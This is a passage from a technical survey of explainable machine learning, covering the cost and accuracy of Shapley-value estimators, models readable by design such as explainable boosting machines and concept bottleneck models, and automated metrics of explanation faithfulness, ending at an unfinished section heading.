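Rundel and colleagues tested budgets from 256 to 8,192 calls. Over 14 problems, ShapleyOG had an average rank of 1.3 to 1.5 at every budget, compared with 2.0 to 2.6 for OddSHAP. It sometimes needed about half as many calls for the same accuracy. Other estimators did better on several problems with 20 features or fewer.

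The choice between ShapleyOG and OddSHAP also depends on how long each call takes. For the larger problems, ShapleyOG's own calculations take about 15 minutes over 8,192 calls. If each call takes 0.01 seconds, the calls add only 82 seconds, and OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner. At 0.1 seconds or more per call, ShapleyOG is more accurate for the same total time. With fewer than ten calls per feature, OddSHAP has no clear advantage over RegressionMSR or LeverageSHAP.

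Witter co-wrote the papers on LeverageSHAP, PolySHAP, OddSHAP and ShapleyOG, so much of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers testing their own methods. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, offer a view from outside it. They show that one formula describes the main part of the error for many of these estimators:

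mean squared error ≈ variance of [ γ(S) × ( v(S) − h(S) ) ] / m

Here m is the number of calls, h is the estimator's approximation of v, and γ(S) is a weight that depends on how often the estimator samples S. An estimator can therefore improve by sampling better or by approximating v better. Without either, halving the typical error takes four times as many calls. Their method, EASE, uses a first batch of calls to choose both the sampling scheme and the approximation. They report that EASE has lower errors than existing estimators, but the ShapleyOG experiments did not include it.

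### Training a second model to explain the first

All of these methods start afresh with each applicant, whereas an amortised explainer learns from many past cases. The best-known example is FastSHAP, from 2022. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, set out its training loss, which is the average over cases x and subsets S of

[ vₓ(S) − vₓ(∅) − Σ φ̂ᵢ(x) ]²

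This is KernelSHAP's regression with a neural network's outputs φ̂ᵢ(x) in place of separately fitted numbers. Each training step adjusts the network to reduce the squared error on past cases and random subsets. Developers don't need to compute true Shapley values.

This loss does not force the outputs to add up to the full gap, so FastSHAP divides any shortfall equally among the features afterwards. For the refused applicant, a perfectly trained network would output 20 for income and 10 for debt. These fall 10 short of 40, and adding 5 to each gives the correct 25 and 15. The correction does not fix a wrong split between the features. A network that outputs 24 and 10 ends up with 27 and 13, which also add up to 40, so checking the total will not reveal the error.

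An explainer can also be trained on Shapley values estimated in advance. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes an explainer for text classifiers in which a sampling method first estimates the values for a set of training texts, and a language model then learns to predict them word by word. Explaining a new text takes one pass through the explainer and no calls to the classifier. Random errors in the training estimates can average out over many texts, but the explainer will learn any systematic error.

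Recent work has extended amortised explainers to new kinds of models. Beechey and Şimşek use one to explain reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. An agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so sampled explanations would soon be out of date. Developers can instead keep training the explainer alongside the agent. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) covers neural operators, networks that map one function to another, such as today's temperatures across a region to tomorrow's. Its explainer trains on grids of several resolutions so that it can also explain predictions on other grids.

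An amortised explainer saves computation only if its owner explains enough cases before replacing the model. If training takes a million model calls and KernelSHAP takes 500 per applicant, a bank starts saving calls after 2,000 applicants. A lender with millions of customers would reach that number quickly, but a hospital that updates a model for a rare disease every few months might not reach it between updates.

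### When v itself is expensive

Conditional Shapley values require additional computation because a dataset may contain few or no cases that match the applicant on the known features. One remedy is to train a regression model for each possible set of known features to predict the original model's output from those features alone. With 14 features, that means training more than 16,000 models.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) avoids this training by using TabPFN, a model pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN takes a table of examples as input and makes predictions for new rows without further training. On an abalone dataset with eight features, it reduced the error by 3.3% compared with the previous best method and cut the running time from about 12 hours to four minutes. On census data with 14 features,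 it was slightly less accurate than the best tree-based method but took three days instead of 35. A lighter version was nearly as accurate and took about 11 hours, which is still a long time for 162 explanations.

### Reusing predictions the model has already made

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, make no additional model calls at all. They start from a record of past inputs and the model's outputs, and fit a simple model that should predict the output as well as possible from any subset J of the features:

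output ≈ F( G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) )

The sum runs over the features in J. G is the starting guess when nothing is known, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is how much that guess should change on learning that feature j has the value xⱼ. F keeps probabilities between 0 and 1 and leaves other outputs unchanged. During training, the program hides features at random (dropout), so a single fit covers all subsets of features. The explanation of a case is its list of fⱼ values.

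Rawal and colleagues timed the method without a graphics processor, on a language model that predicts the outcomes of Indian court appeals. The first explanation took 1,160 seconds, including training, and each further one took less than 0.1 milliseconds. SHAP took 1,320 seconds per explanation on average. Rawal and colleagues note that the method can produce 13 million further explanations in the time SHAP takes to produce one, but that ratio ignores the training. For the 101 cases in the experiment, the method's total is under 20 minutes and SHAP's is about 37 hours, roughly 115 times as long.

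Rule of Thumb is faster than SHAP, but it measures how well a feature predicts the model's output, whereas SHAP measures how the output changes when the feature is altered. In one example, a model gave a 30-year-old patient a 23.5% probability of diabetes. Both methods ranked glucose as the most important feature, but the patient's age raised the probability according to SHAP and lowered it according to Rule of Thumb.

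For the lender's model, which uses income and ignores postcodes, Rule of Thumb would assign the postcode almost as much influence as income, as conditional SHAP does. The method can even assign importance to information the model never received, so it cannot establish whether the model uses postcodes.

Working only with real cases also helps guard against deception. SHAP has to query the model on artificial cases, as does LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input. A dishonest developer can build a model that detects such cases and gives unbiased outputs for them. Rawal and colleagues tested models of this kind that secretly relied on race or gender. Rule of Thumb ranked the hidden feature as the most important in more than 89% of explanations in each of ten experiments. SHAP and LIME did so in at most 5%, with one exception.

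### Explaining long texts

Language models combine the two main causes of heavy computation, because each call is slow and every word can count as a feature. Some effects also depend on combinations of words, as when "not" reverses the meaning of "good". A text of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs, and fitting a term for each would take far too many calls.

SPEX and ProxySPEX, both from 2025, assume that only a few combinations of words matter. They write v as a sum of terms, one for each group of words. Each term has a fixed size, and its sign depends on whether the number of visible words in the group is even or odd. SPEX uses signal-processing techniques to find the large terms without checking every group, but it needs tens of thousands of model calls. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many. It fits decision trees to the model's outputs for partly hidden texts and reads the large terms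 off the trees. OddSHAP uses the same procedure to select its combinations.

ProxySPEX is best suited to small budgets. According to Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, it beats KernelSHAP with fewer than five calls per feature and is about equal to it above that. At five calls per word, a 1,000-word text still needs 5,000 calls, which take 83 minutes at one second each. With larger budgets, the trees limit accuracy, because their Shapley values may not converge to the language model's however many calls the user makes. In the OddSHAP benchmark, an estimator that relied on the trees alone had an average rank of only 5.00.

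Nobody can check Shapley estimates for a long text against exact values, because computing those values for 1,000 features would take 2^1000 model calls. The film-review excerpts in the OddSHAP and ShapleyOG benchmarks have 14 features each, so their results are weak evidence of accuracy on longer texts such as contracts or medical records.

### Is SHAP or LIME faster?

Published comparisons disagree about whether LIME or SHAP is faster. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, describe LIME as much faster, especially with tree-based models. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, timed both on an ensemble of trees and found LIME far slower, and the gap grew with the number of cases and features.

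The SHAP algorithm in that test was TreeSHAP, which computes its values directly from the trees. LIME has to sample data and fit a new linear model for each case, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the same reason for LIME's heavier computation. For tree models, then, SHAP is faster as long as the user chooses TreeSHAP. LIME could be faster only if the user instead applied a general-purpose SHAP algorithm, such as KernelSHAP, to the trees.

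For other models, whether SHAP or LIME needs fewer model calls depends on the settings. Rawal and colleagues give typical defaults of 500 calls per explanation for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME. But 500 calls are enough only if SHAP fills in the unknown features from a single reference case. If it averages over 200 reference cases, evaluating 500 feature subsets takes 100,000 calls. SHAP can therefore need a tenth of LIME's calls or 20 times as many. A runtime comparison means little unless researchers report the algorithm, the explained model, the number of samples and the number of reference cases.

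### Running time is not energy

Researchers usually report model calls or seconds, and direct measurements of the energy explanations use are hard to find. Rawal and colleagues argue that Rule of Thumb's speed would directly reduce environmental impact, but they infer this from running times.

Fewer calls to the same model on the same machine should save energy, but a shorter run is weaker evidence of energy savings when the hardware differs. Olsen and Christensen caution that their four minutes on a graphics processor are not directly comparable with 12 hours on an ordinary one. The run on the graphics processor is 180 times shorter, but if that processor draws 150 watts and the ordinary one 15, it uses only 18 times less energy. Spreading work over many processors can shorten the wait without saving any energy, and an amortised explainer uses energy for training even if it is never used.

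### A precise answer to which question?

Estimation error is the distance between an estimate and the exact Shapley value for a chosen value function v. It does not measure whether that v, or the Shapley value itself, answers the user's question.

Versions of the Shapley value are difficult to compare when each has its own algorithm, because a difference between two explanations may come from the definition or from the approximation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) uses amortised explainers to separate the two. It keeps the computation method the same and changes only how an absent feature is represented, so any remaining difference should come from the definition.

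Even an exact attribution describes only one model, and an equally good model may produce a different attribution. Salih and colleagues trained four classifiers to recognise people who had had a heart attack, using ten features. The classifiers were about equally accurate, and SHAP ranked the same three features among the most informative in most of them, but the order of the other features varied considerably. Body mass index ranked last in two models and third in another.

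Explanations of a model can mislead when people treat them as findings about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 studies that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% did this. In simulations with known true relationships, the explanations were often right on average but sometimes badly wrong about the direction or relative strength of an effect, even when the model predicted well. Correlated features were a major cause of these errors. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing the explanations of several equally accurate models, because disagreement is a sign that the attributions may not reflect the data.

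## Measured cost and accuracy of models readable by design

A model that is readable by design needs no post-hoc explanation, because the arithmetic that produces the score is also the explanation. The work comes instead during training, when a developer has to find a model that is both accurate and simple enough to read.

How much computation this saves depends on the alternative. A bank that uses boosted trees would save little, because TreeSHAP explained a prediction from 1,000 trees in 0.08 seconds. The bank would save more if it used a tabular foundation model, a pretrained network such as TabPFN. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports 0.44 seconds to predict 1,000 rows. At that rate, the 100,000 predictions that KernelSHAP can need for one explanation take 44 seconds, and explaining 10,000 refusals would take five days.

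### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because it would then be a readable model with the same outputs, and nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person it concerns cannot tell which. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes post-hoc methods as approximations that may misstate how a model reached its decision.

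This argument works best against methods like LIME, which replace the original model with a simpler one. An exact Shapley value is a correct answer to a narrow question, but it leaves out most of what the model does.

Rudin also claimed that a carefully built simple model usually predicts about as well as a complex one when the data consist of meaningful features, as in lending or criminal justice.

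### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a generalised additive model, which means that it adds up separate contributions from the features. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) credits its development to Microsoft Research. Its formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome and β₀ is a constant. Each fᵢ is a curve that gives the contribution of feature i at every possible value. The second sum covers a few chosen pairs of features. The function g leaves quantities such as prices unchanged but converts a probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Contributions to a yes-or-no prediction are therefore in log-odds, which are hard to read without practice. One extra unit raises a risk of 50% to 73%, but a risk of 90% only to 96%.

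The pair terms can show the effect of a combination of two features separately, whereas Shapley values divide it between the features. The refused applicant in the introduction received 25 points for income and 15 for debt, but 10 of those 40 points arose only from the combination. If income and debt are independent and the pair term averages zero over either feature, an EBM would show the score of 90 as 50 + 20 for income + 10 for debt + 10 for having both problems at once.

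The algorithm goes through the features in turn. For each one, it fits a very small tree to the remaining errors, using that feature alone, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the feature's curve. After many rounds, it merges each feature's trees into one lookup table. It then looks for the pairs of features that would reduce the remaining errors most and fits those in the same way. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes choosing the pairs with the help of a foundation model instead. According to *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026), the running time of this kind of boosting grows in proportion to the number of features and slightly faster than the number of cases.

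An additive model makes a prediction by looking up one number per term and adding them up, and the list of terms is the explanation. For a credit model with 23 features, the list has 23 numbers, plus one for each pair chosen from the 253 possible. A Shapley estimator adds no information for a model without pairs. When *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) applied KernelSHAP to an additive model, the estimates fell on the curve that the model already displayed.

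### Does readability cost accuracy?

*TabArena* (2025) is a public benchmark of 51 datasets that ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. A method rated 400 points above another is expected to win ten times for every loss, and an untuned random forest is set at 1,000. The table gives ratings from October 2026, which *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces in full. "Tuned" here means a blend of the best models from the benchmark's trials of many settings.

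| Method | All 51 datasets | 38 classification | 13 regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 |
| EBM, tuned | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| XGBoost, default | 1,209 | 1,225 | 1,212 |
| EBM, default | 1,192 | 1,245 | 1,043 |
| Linear models, tuned | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

For classification, which includes most lending decisions, the EBM comes close to boosted trees. With default settings it is slightly ahead of XGBoost, but after tuning its rating implies that it would lose about 59% of comparisons. For regression, which predicts a quantity, it would lose about 84%. Against the foundation model Kumo-Tabular, it would lose about 98% of comparisons over all 51 datasets. A version of LimiX-2, a newer foundation model, is ahead of Kumo-Tabular in the November 2026 ranking in *Seldon TFM family* (2026).

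Elo counts wins regardless of their size. TabArena also reports that the best method on each dataset has, on average, 20.6% lower error than the tuned EBM and 17.8% lower error than tuned XGBoost. On yes-or-no problems, the error is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case below a random negative one. If an EBM ranks such pairs correctly 80% of the time, a 20.6% lower error means ranking them correctly about 84% of the time. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical advantage of foundation models over boosted trees at two to four percentage points of accuracy, though it tested earlier models than those now in the lead.

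On some problems, models readable by design are about as accurate as less readable ones. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine (EBM) with nine other methods on health-survey data. The EBM scored 0.8430, the boosted-tree method CatBoost 0.8439 and the foundation model TabICL 0.8440. These differences are well within the margin of 0.005 that the researchers had set in advance. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took 1,154 seconds on a graphics processor.

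Training an EBM does not take long either, unless the developer tunes it heavily. In TabArena's 2025 measurements, a default EBM trained in 4.67 seconds per 1,000 rows and default XGBoost in 1.94. Tuning raised the EBM's time to 1,332 seconds, 285 times as long, and XGBoost's to 693. A blend of several EBMs is also harder to read than a single one, because each EBM has different curves.

Researchers disagreed about whether interpretability reduces accuracy before any of these models existed. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding from more than 15 years earlier that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, concluded that tabular data show no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.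 That conclusion is compatible with the TabArena ratings, since an average gap still leaves many datasets without one. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) suggests that additive models do worse when the outcome depends on combinations of many features at once.

Rudin's claim was easier to defend when boosted trees were the main alternative. In 2026, a lender that rules out foundation models loses some accuracy on the typical dataset, but may lose none on its own data. The lender can check by training both kinds of model and comparing their accuracy. Training a default EBM takes minutes on a dataset of ordinary size.

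### Sparse decision trees

Of the models discussed here, a short decision tree gives the smallest explanation. A tree six levels deep has up to 64 leaves, but the explanation for any one applicant is a path of at most six questions.

The usual way to build a tree is greedy. The algorithm picks the question that helps most at once, then repeats this within each branch, and never reconsiders. Optimal sparse trees instead minimise a single objective over all possible trees:

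share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

The penalty λ is added to a tree's error rate once for each leaf. With 1,000 past loans and λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than ten mistakes. The penalty also limits the size of the tree. If 300 of the loans went bad, a single-leaf tree that approves every loan has a total of 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.31. A tree with more than 31 leaves would exceed that total from the penalty alone, so it can't be optimal.

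*RS-ORT* (2025) cites a 1976 proof by Hyafil and Rivest that constructing optimal binary decision trees is NP-complete, so finding the best tree is hard in the worst case. Computing Shapley values for a finished tree takes polynomial time if the features are independent, so building the best tree can be harder than explaining it.

*Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) describes branch and bound, the search method that practical algorithms use. Once the first question is fixed, the best tree combines the best subtrees for the "yes" and "no" cases, so the search can find each subtree separately. It discards most candidates by calculating the lowest objective value they could reach.

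Suppose the best tree so far has four leaves and misclassifies 12% of the 1,000 loans. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, its score is 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16, where lower is better. Another candidate first splits on whether the applicant has a job and refuses everyone without one, which misclassifies 150 loans. The other branch needs at least one leaf, so the score cannot be lower than 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17. The algorithm can therefore drop every tree that begins this way without examining the rest of it. It also doesn't need to split any leaf with ten mistakes or fewer, because even a perfect split would reduce the error by at most 0.01 and add 0.01 for the extra leaf.

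Billa and colleagues tested 16 combinations of readable method and task on 216 datasets, with one processor core per run. An optimal-tree algorithm called GOSDT took about 100 times as long to train as a greedy one. Its trees had significantly fewer nodes but were slightly less accurate on new cases. GOSDT's trees are "optimal" in the sense that they minimise penalised error on the training data, and the algorithm must first convert every feature into yes-or-no questions.

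EBMs ranked first in the same study for both regression and classification, though the other classifiers were hard to rank against each other. For regression, the EBM's lead over symbolic regression was not statistically significant. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, used the full five minutes allowed for each training run. TabArena's ranking doesn't include single decision trees, and Billa and colleagues compared readable methods only with each other, so neither benchmark measures how far a sparse tree falls behind a foundation model.

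### Concept bottleneck models

Additive models and trees need features that mean something on their own, such as income. A single pixel means nothing, so a readable image classifier has to create its meaningful features first. A concept bottleneck model, a design that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this in two steps:

input x → concepts c = φ(x) → output y = ψ(c)

A neural network φ scores the picture for each named concept, and ψ, often a weighted sum, predicts the output from those scores alone. Training minimises the concept error and the final output error together. The explanation lists the concepts with their scores and weights. A user can also correct a score, for example when the model has missed a bird's red head, and the prediction changes accordingly.

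The original design shifts a lot of work to the people who prepare the data, who have to supply a million labels for 10,000 pictures and 100 concepts. Later versions, including the woodpecker classifier in the introduction, use a language model to propose the concepts and a vision-language model to score how well each concept fits each picture. This makes labelling much less work, but a concept's name is then only as reliable as the model that scored it. *Chat-CBM* (2025) also gives the concepts as words to a language model, which predicts the output from them. This improved accuracy and gave users more ways to intervene, but it requires running a language model for every prediction.

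Accuracy falls when the list of concepts is incomplete. If no concept covers the beak, a classifier cannot separate two species that differ only in their beaks. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes hybrid models that add an unlabelled channel next to the concepts to carry whatever the list leaves out. These models recover some accuracy, but part of each prediction cannot be traced to a named concept.

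### Language models with readable parts

The main reply to Rudin, given by Moshkovitz and colleagues, is that large language models have no known readable equivalent. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) also finds that readable designs typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks.

The largest recent attempt is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe placing a concept layer just before the model's output. No list of concepts existed for text on this scale, so they built a program that extracted over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and labelled the training text with them.

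Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six ordinary models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, had averages from 48.2% to 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. On one mathematics test, Steerling-8B solved 8.0% of the problems, while the best of the six solved 31.4%. On another, it scored 44.4%, about the average of the six. All six date from early 2025 or before and are far behind the strongest models of late 2026. They also differ from Steerling-8B in training data and design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the concept layer.

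In a second, closer comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the layer on the same text, over a thousandfold range of computation. They concluded that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. The smallest models are a poor guide to this because the layer makes up about 89% of a model with ten million parameters but 4% of Steerling-8B, so the penalty at first shrinks at a rate that will not continue. A straight-line extrapolation from the small models predicted a loss (prediction error on text) of 2.25 for Steerling-8B. A curve that allows for levelling off predicted 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72.

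The explanations are also only partly readable. Steerling-8B explains each word or word fragment it produces with up to 160 concepts, 128 of which have no names. By the team's measure, the whole concept layer, including the unnamed concepts, accounts for 87.6% of a prediction, and the rest bypasses it.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network itself simpler. They trained small models on Python code and forced most of the connection weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its ability to do the task. What remained was about 16 times smaller than what remained of an ordinary model with the same loss. The part used to choose between a single and a double quotation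 mark when closing a text string has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

They tested their interpretation of one such circuit by using it to predict when the model would fail. The circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. It did, and long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that many single weights in these models can be explained, unlike those in ordinary models.

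This is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible description, but interpreting each circuit by hand took a researcher about a day, and zeroing more weights made the models less capable. Gao and colleagues call such models very inefficient to train and run, and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

### When a readable model misleads

An EBM's curves give a complete account of its arithmetic, but they can still mislead when features are correlated. Suppose that a dataset contains monthly income and monthly tax payments, and that one determines the other exactly. The model could then add any amount h to the income curve and subtract the same amount from the tax curve:

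f₁(income) + f₂(tax) = [ f₁(income) + h ] + [ f₂(tax) − h ]

Here h can vary with income without changing any prediction. One version of the model may show that risk falls steeply with income, and another that income hardly matters and tax accounts for the whole effect. A third could show risk rising with income, while the tax curve cancels the effect. A loan officer who reads only the income curve would draw a different conclusion from each. Real features are rarely tied this closely, but strong correlation still allows quite different curves to produce similar predictions. Statisticians call the problem concurvity, and *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) cites a remedy that penalises correlated curves during training.

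Concept bottleneck models have a different weakness, concept leakage, in which the concept scores carry information that does not belong to the concepts. This can happen because scores are usually numbers rather than a yes or no, and training also rewards accuracy on the final output. A loan model might score "stable employment" at 0.91 for applicants from the south and 0.93 for applicants from the north with equally stable jobs. If the final step gives that score a large weight, where applicants live affects the decision, but the explanation mentions only employment.

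Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, developed two scores for leakage. One measures how much excess information the predicted concepts carry about the final output, and the other measures how much they carry about other concepts. They found both kinds of leakage in concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that leakage also makes interventions less reliable, since correcting a concept's predicted value may not remove the extra information it carries.

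Rounding every concept score to yes or no limits leakage, because 22 such concepts can pass on at most 22 bits of information, while unrounded scores have no practical limit. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that yes-or-no concepts still leak, though less. Chat-CBM avoids leakage through scores by passing on words instead, but it has less information to use when the concept list is incomplete.

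Some researchers doubt that leakage is always a fault. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) examines a model with 22 named concepts and 500 unlabelled values. It argues that when the named concepts cannot determine the answer, a leaky model is not worse under any clear definition of interpretability. It also argues that experts can still correct such a model if its training prepared it for corrections. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also treats some leakage as benign, but warns that users can do harm by correcting only some of the concepts.

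The disagreement is partly about what the concepts are for. An ornithologist who wants to fix a classifier's mistakes may accept leakage if corrections work, but a lender that has to show it ignored postcodes cannot rely on a leaky concept layer, even if the model responds well to corrections.

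## Automated scores and benchmarks for explanation quality

Leakage scores are one kind of functionally grounded evaluation, but most automated tests assess feature attributions. These tests alter the input and compare the change in the model's output with the change the attribution implies.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's output after each step. If the ranking is right, the output falls quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds features in the same order, so a large area is good.

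Suppose a model adds up three features that contribute 3, 2 and 1 points. Removing them in the right order gives outputs of 6, 3, 1 and 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 4.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 7, while the reverse order gives 11:

| Ranking | Outputs in deletion | Area | Outputs in insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right order (3, 2, 1) | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 7 | 0, 3, 5, 6 | 11 |
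| Reverse order (1, 2, 3) | 6, 5, 3, 0 | 11 | 0, 1, 3, 6 | 7 |

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, which here gives 4 for the right order and −4 for the reverse. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, deletion shows whether the top-ranked features are necessary for the model's output, and insertion shows whether they are sufficient.

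Neither the deletion test nor the insertion test can rank features that work only in combination. Suppose a model outputs 6 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise. Removing either feature reduces the output to 0, so the deletion curve is 6, 0, 0, with an area of 3, whichever feature is removed first. The insertion curve is 0, 0, 6, which also has an area of 3. An explanation that gives the features 5 points and 1 point therefore scores the same as one that gives them 1 and 5.

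Both tests also use only the order of the features, so in the three-feature model, attributions of 100, 2 and 1 would get the same perfect score as the correct 3, 2 and 1.

### Comparing attributions with changes in output

Faithfulness correlation takes the size of the attributions into account. The test picks many random subsets of the features and sums the attributions in each. It then removes each subset from the input, records how far the output drops, and calculates the correlation between the sums and the drops. A score of 1 means a perfect positive correlation, and −1 means a perfect negative one. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses the faithfulness estimate, which works in much the same way but usually removes features one at a time or in small groups.

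A correlation does not change when every attribution doubles, so attributions of 6, 4 and 2 would also score 1 in the three-feature model. Infidelity, another common measure, penalises this error because it is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the actual change. If the test removes the three features one at a time, the correct attributions have an infidelity of 0 and the doubled ones have (9 + 4 + 1) / 3 ≈ 4.7.

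Infidelity can give exact Shapley values a worse score than other attributions. In the model that needs both features, each has a Shapley value of 3. Removing the first feature, the second or both lowers the output by 6, but the Shapley values predict falls of 3, 3 and 6, so their infidelity is (9 + 9 + 0) / 3 = 6. Attributions of 4 and 4 predict falls of 4, 4 and 8, which gives a lower, and therefore better, infidelity of 4, even though they add up to 8 when the output is 6. A completeness test, which checks that the attributions add up to the right total, would rank the Shapley values higher. The rankings differ because the two tests define a good attribution differently.

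### Unnatural inputs

Most models need a value for every feature, so "removing" a feature usually means replacing its value. Researchers use zeros, averages, random noise, blurring, or values from other cases. All of these can produce inputs unlike any in the training data. If a bank sets an applicant's income to zero but leaves her mortgage payments at £2,000 a month, the training data probably contains no similar applicant. The model's score may then change because the combination is unusual, which makes the change a poor measure of how much the model relied on income.

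The choice of replacement also affects the scores, so *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* evaluates each method with two replacements. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) argues that scores from different papers are not reliably comparable, because researchers choose replacement values and masking thresholds inconsistently.

Remove-and-retrain, introduced by Hooker and colleagues in 2019, is meant to avoid the problem of unnatural inputs. It removes the features an explanation ranks highest from the training data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on incomplete inputs, the incomplete inputs used to test it resemble its training data.

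The drawback of remove-and-retrain is that it measures a different model from the one being explained. If the original model uses income, and tax payments contain the same information, a model retrained without income can learn from tax payments and be just as accurate. An explanation that correctly named income would then score badly. Dembinsky and colleagues add that remove-and-retrain evaluates an explanation method on average, so it cannot show whether one applicant's explanation was right.

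### Randomisation, stability and sparsity

Two other tests closely resemble the one by Adebayo and colleagues, which randomises a network's weights and checks that its heatmaps change. One trains a model on data with shuffled labels, so that the model can only memorise them, and checks that its explanations differ from those of a properly trained model. The other shifts every input by a fixed amount and adjusts the network's first layer to cancel the shift. Since the outputs stay the same, the explanations should too.

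Randomisation tests can expose bad methods, but passing one does not show that a method is good. A program that returned random numbers as attributions would pass the weight randomisation test, because its output changes every time.

Stability tests measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A common score divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input. Two applicants who earn £30,000 and £30,010 should normally get almost the same explanation. But a method that names income for every applicant is perfectly stable. And if the model has a cut-off at £30,005, a faithful explanation should differ between the two applicants.

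Sparsity tests measure how short an explanation is. They may count the features with an attribution above some threshold, the questions in a decision tree or the words in a written explanation. Some researchers use the explanation's file size. An explanation that names a single irrelevant feature gets an excellent score, so a sparsity score means little without a test of faithfulness. Finding out whether people understand shorter explanations better requires experiments with people.

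### Forty-one groups of metrics

Dembinsky and colleagues found more than 400 metrics in their 362 sources and sorted them into 41 groups, based on what each metric measures and how. They also defined seven desiderata, or qualities that an explanation should have:

| Desideratum | An explanation should | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | be short | Count the features it names |
| Plausibility | match what people expect | Compare it with regions that people marked |
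| Coverage | be available for every case | Count the cases without one |
| Fidelity (faithfulness) | reflect what the model does | Deletion curve |
| Continuity | be similar for similar cases | Change the input slightly |
| Consistency | be the same on every run | Repeat the calculation |
| Efficiency | take little computation | Time it |

Faithfulness has by far the most metrics, with 18 groups that target it directly. Efficiency has one group, execution time, which covers 34 of the sources. Most of these sources give the seconds needed to produce an explanation for a fixed input, model and dataset on specified hardware. A few give a formula for how the number of steps grows with problem size, and one also considers how well the work can run in parallel. Dembinsky and colleagues count portability, the range of models a method can explain, as part of efficiency, but found no metric for it.

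The number of groups does not show which qualities matter most. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that efficiency has few metrics because it is easy to measure. They treat faithfulness as the foundation and efficiency as a bonus, since a fast explanation is useless if it is unrelated to the model. They also note that few metrics have a threshold for a good score, and recommend using several metrics and comparing the results with those of random explanations.

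The tests can also take a lot of computation. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* measured faithfulness on 1,000 images but randomisation and robustness on only 100, because those metrics took too much computation to run on all 1,000.

### Tests with a planted answer

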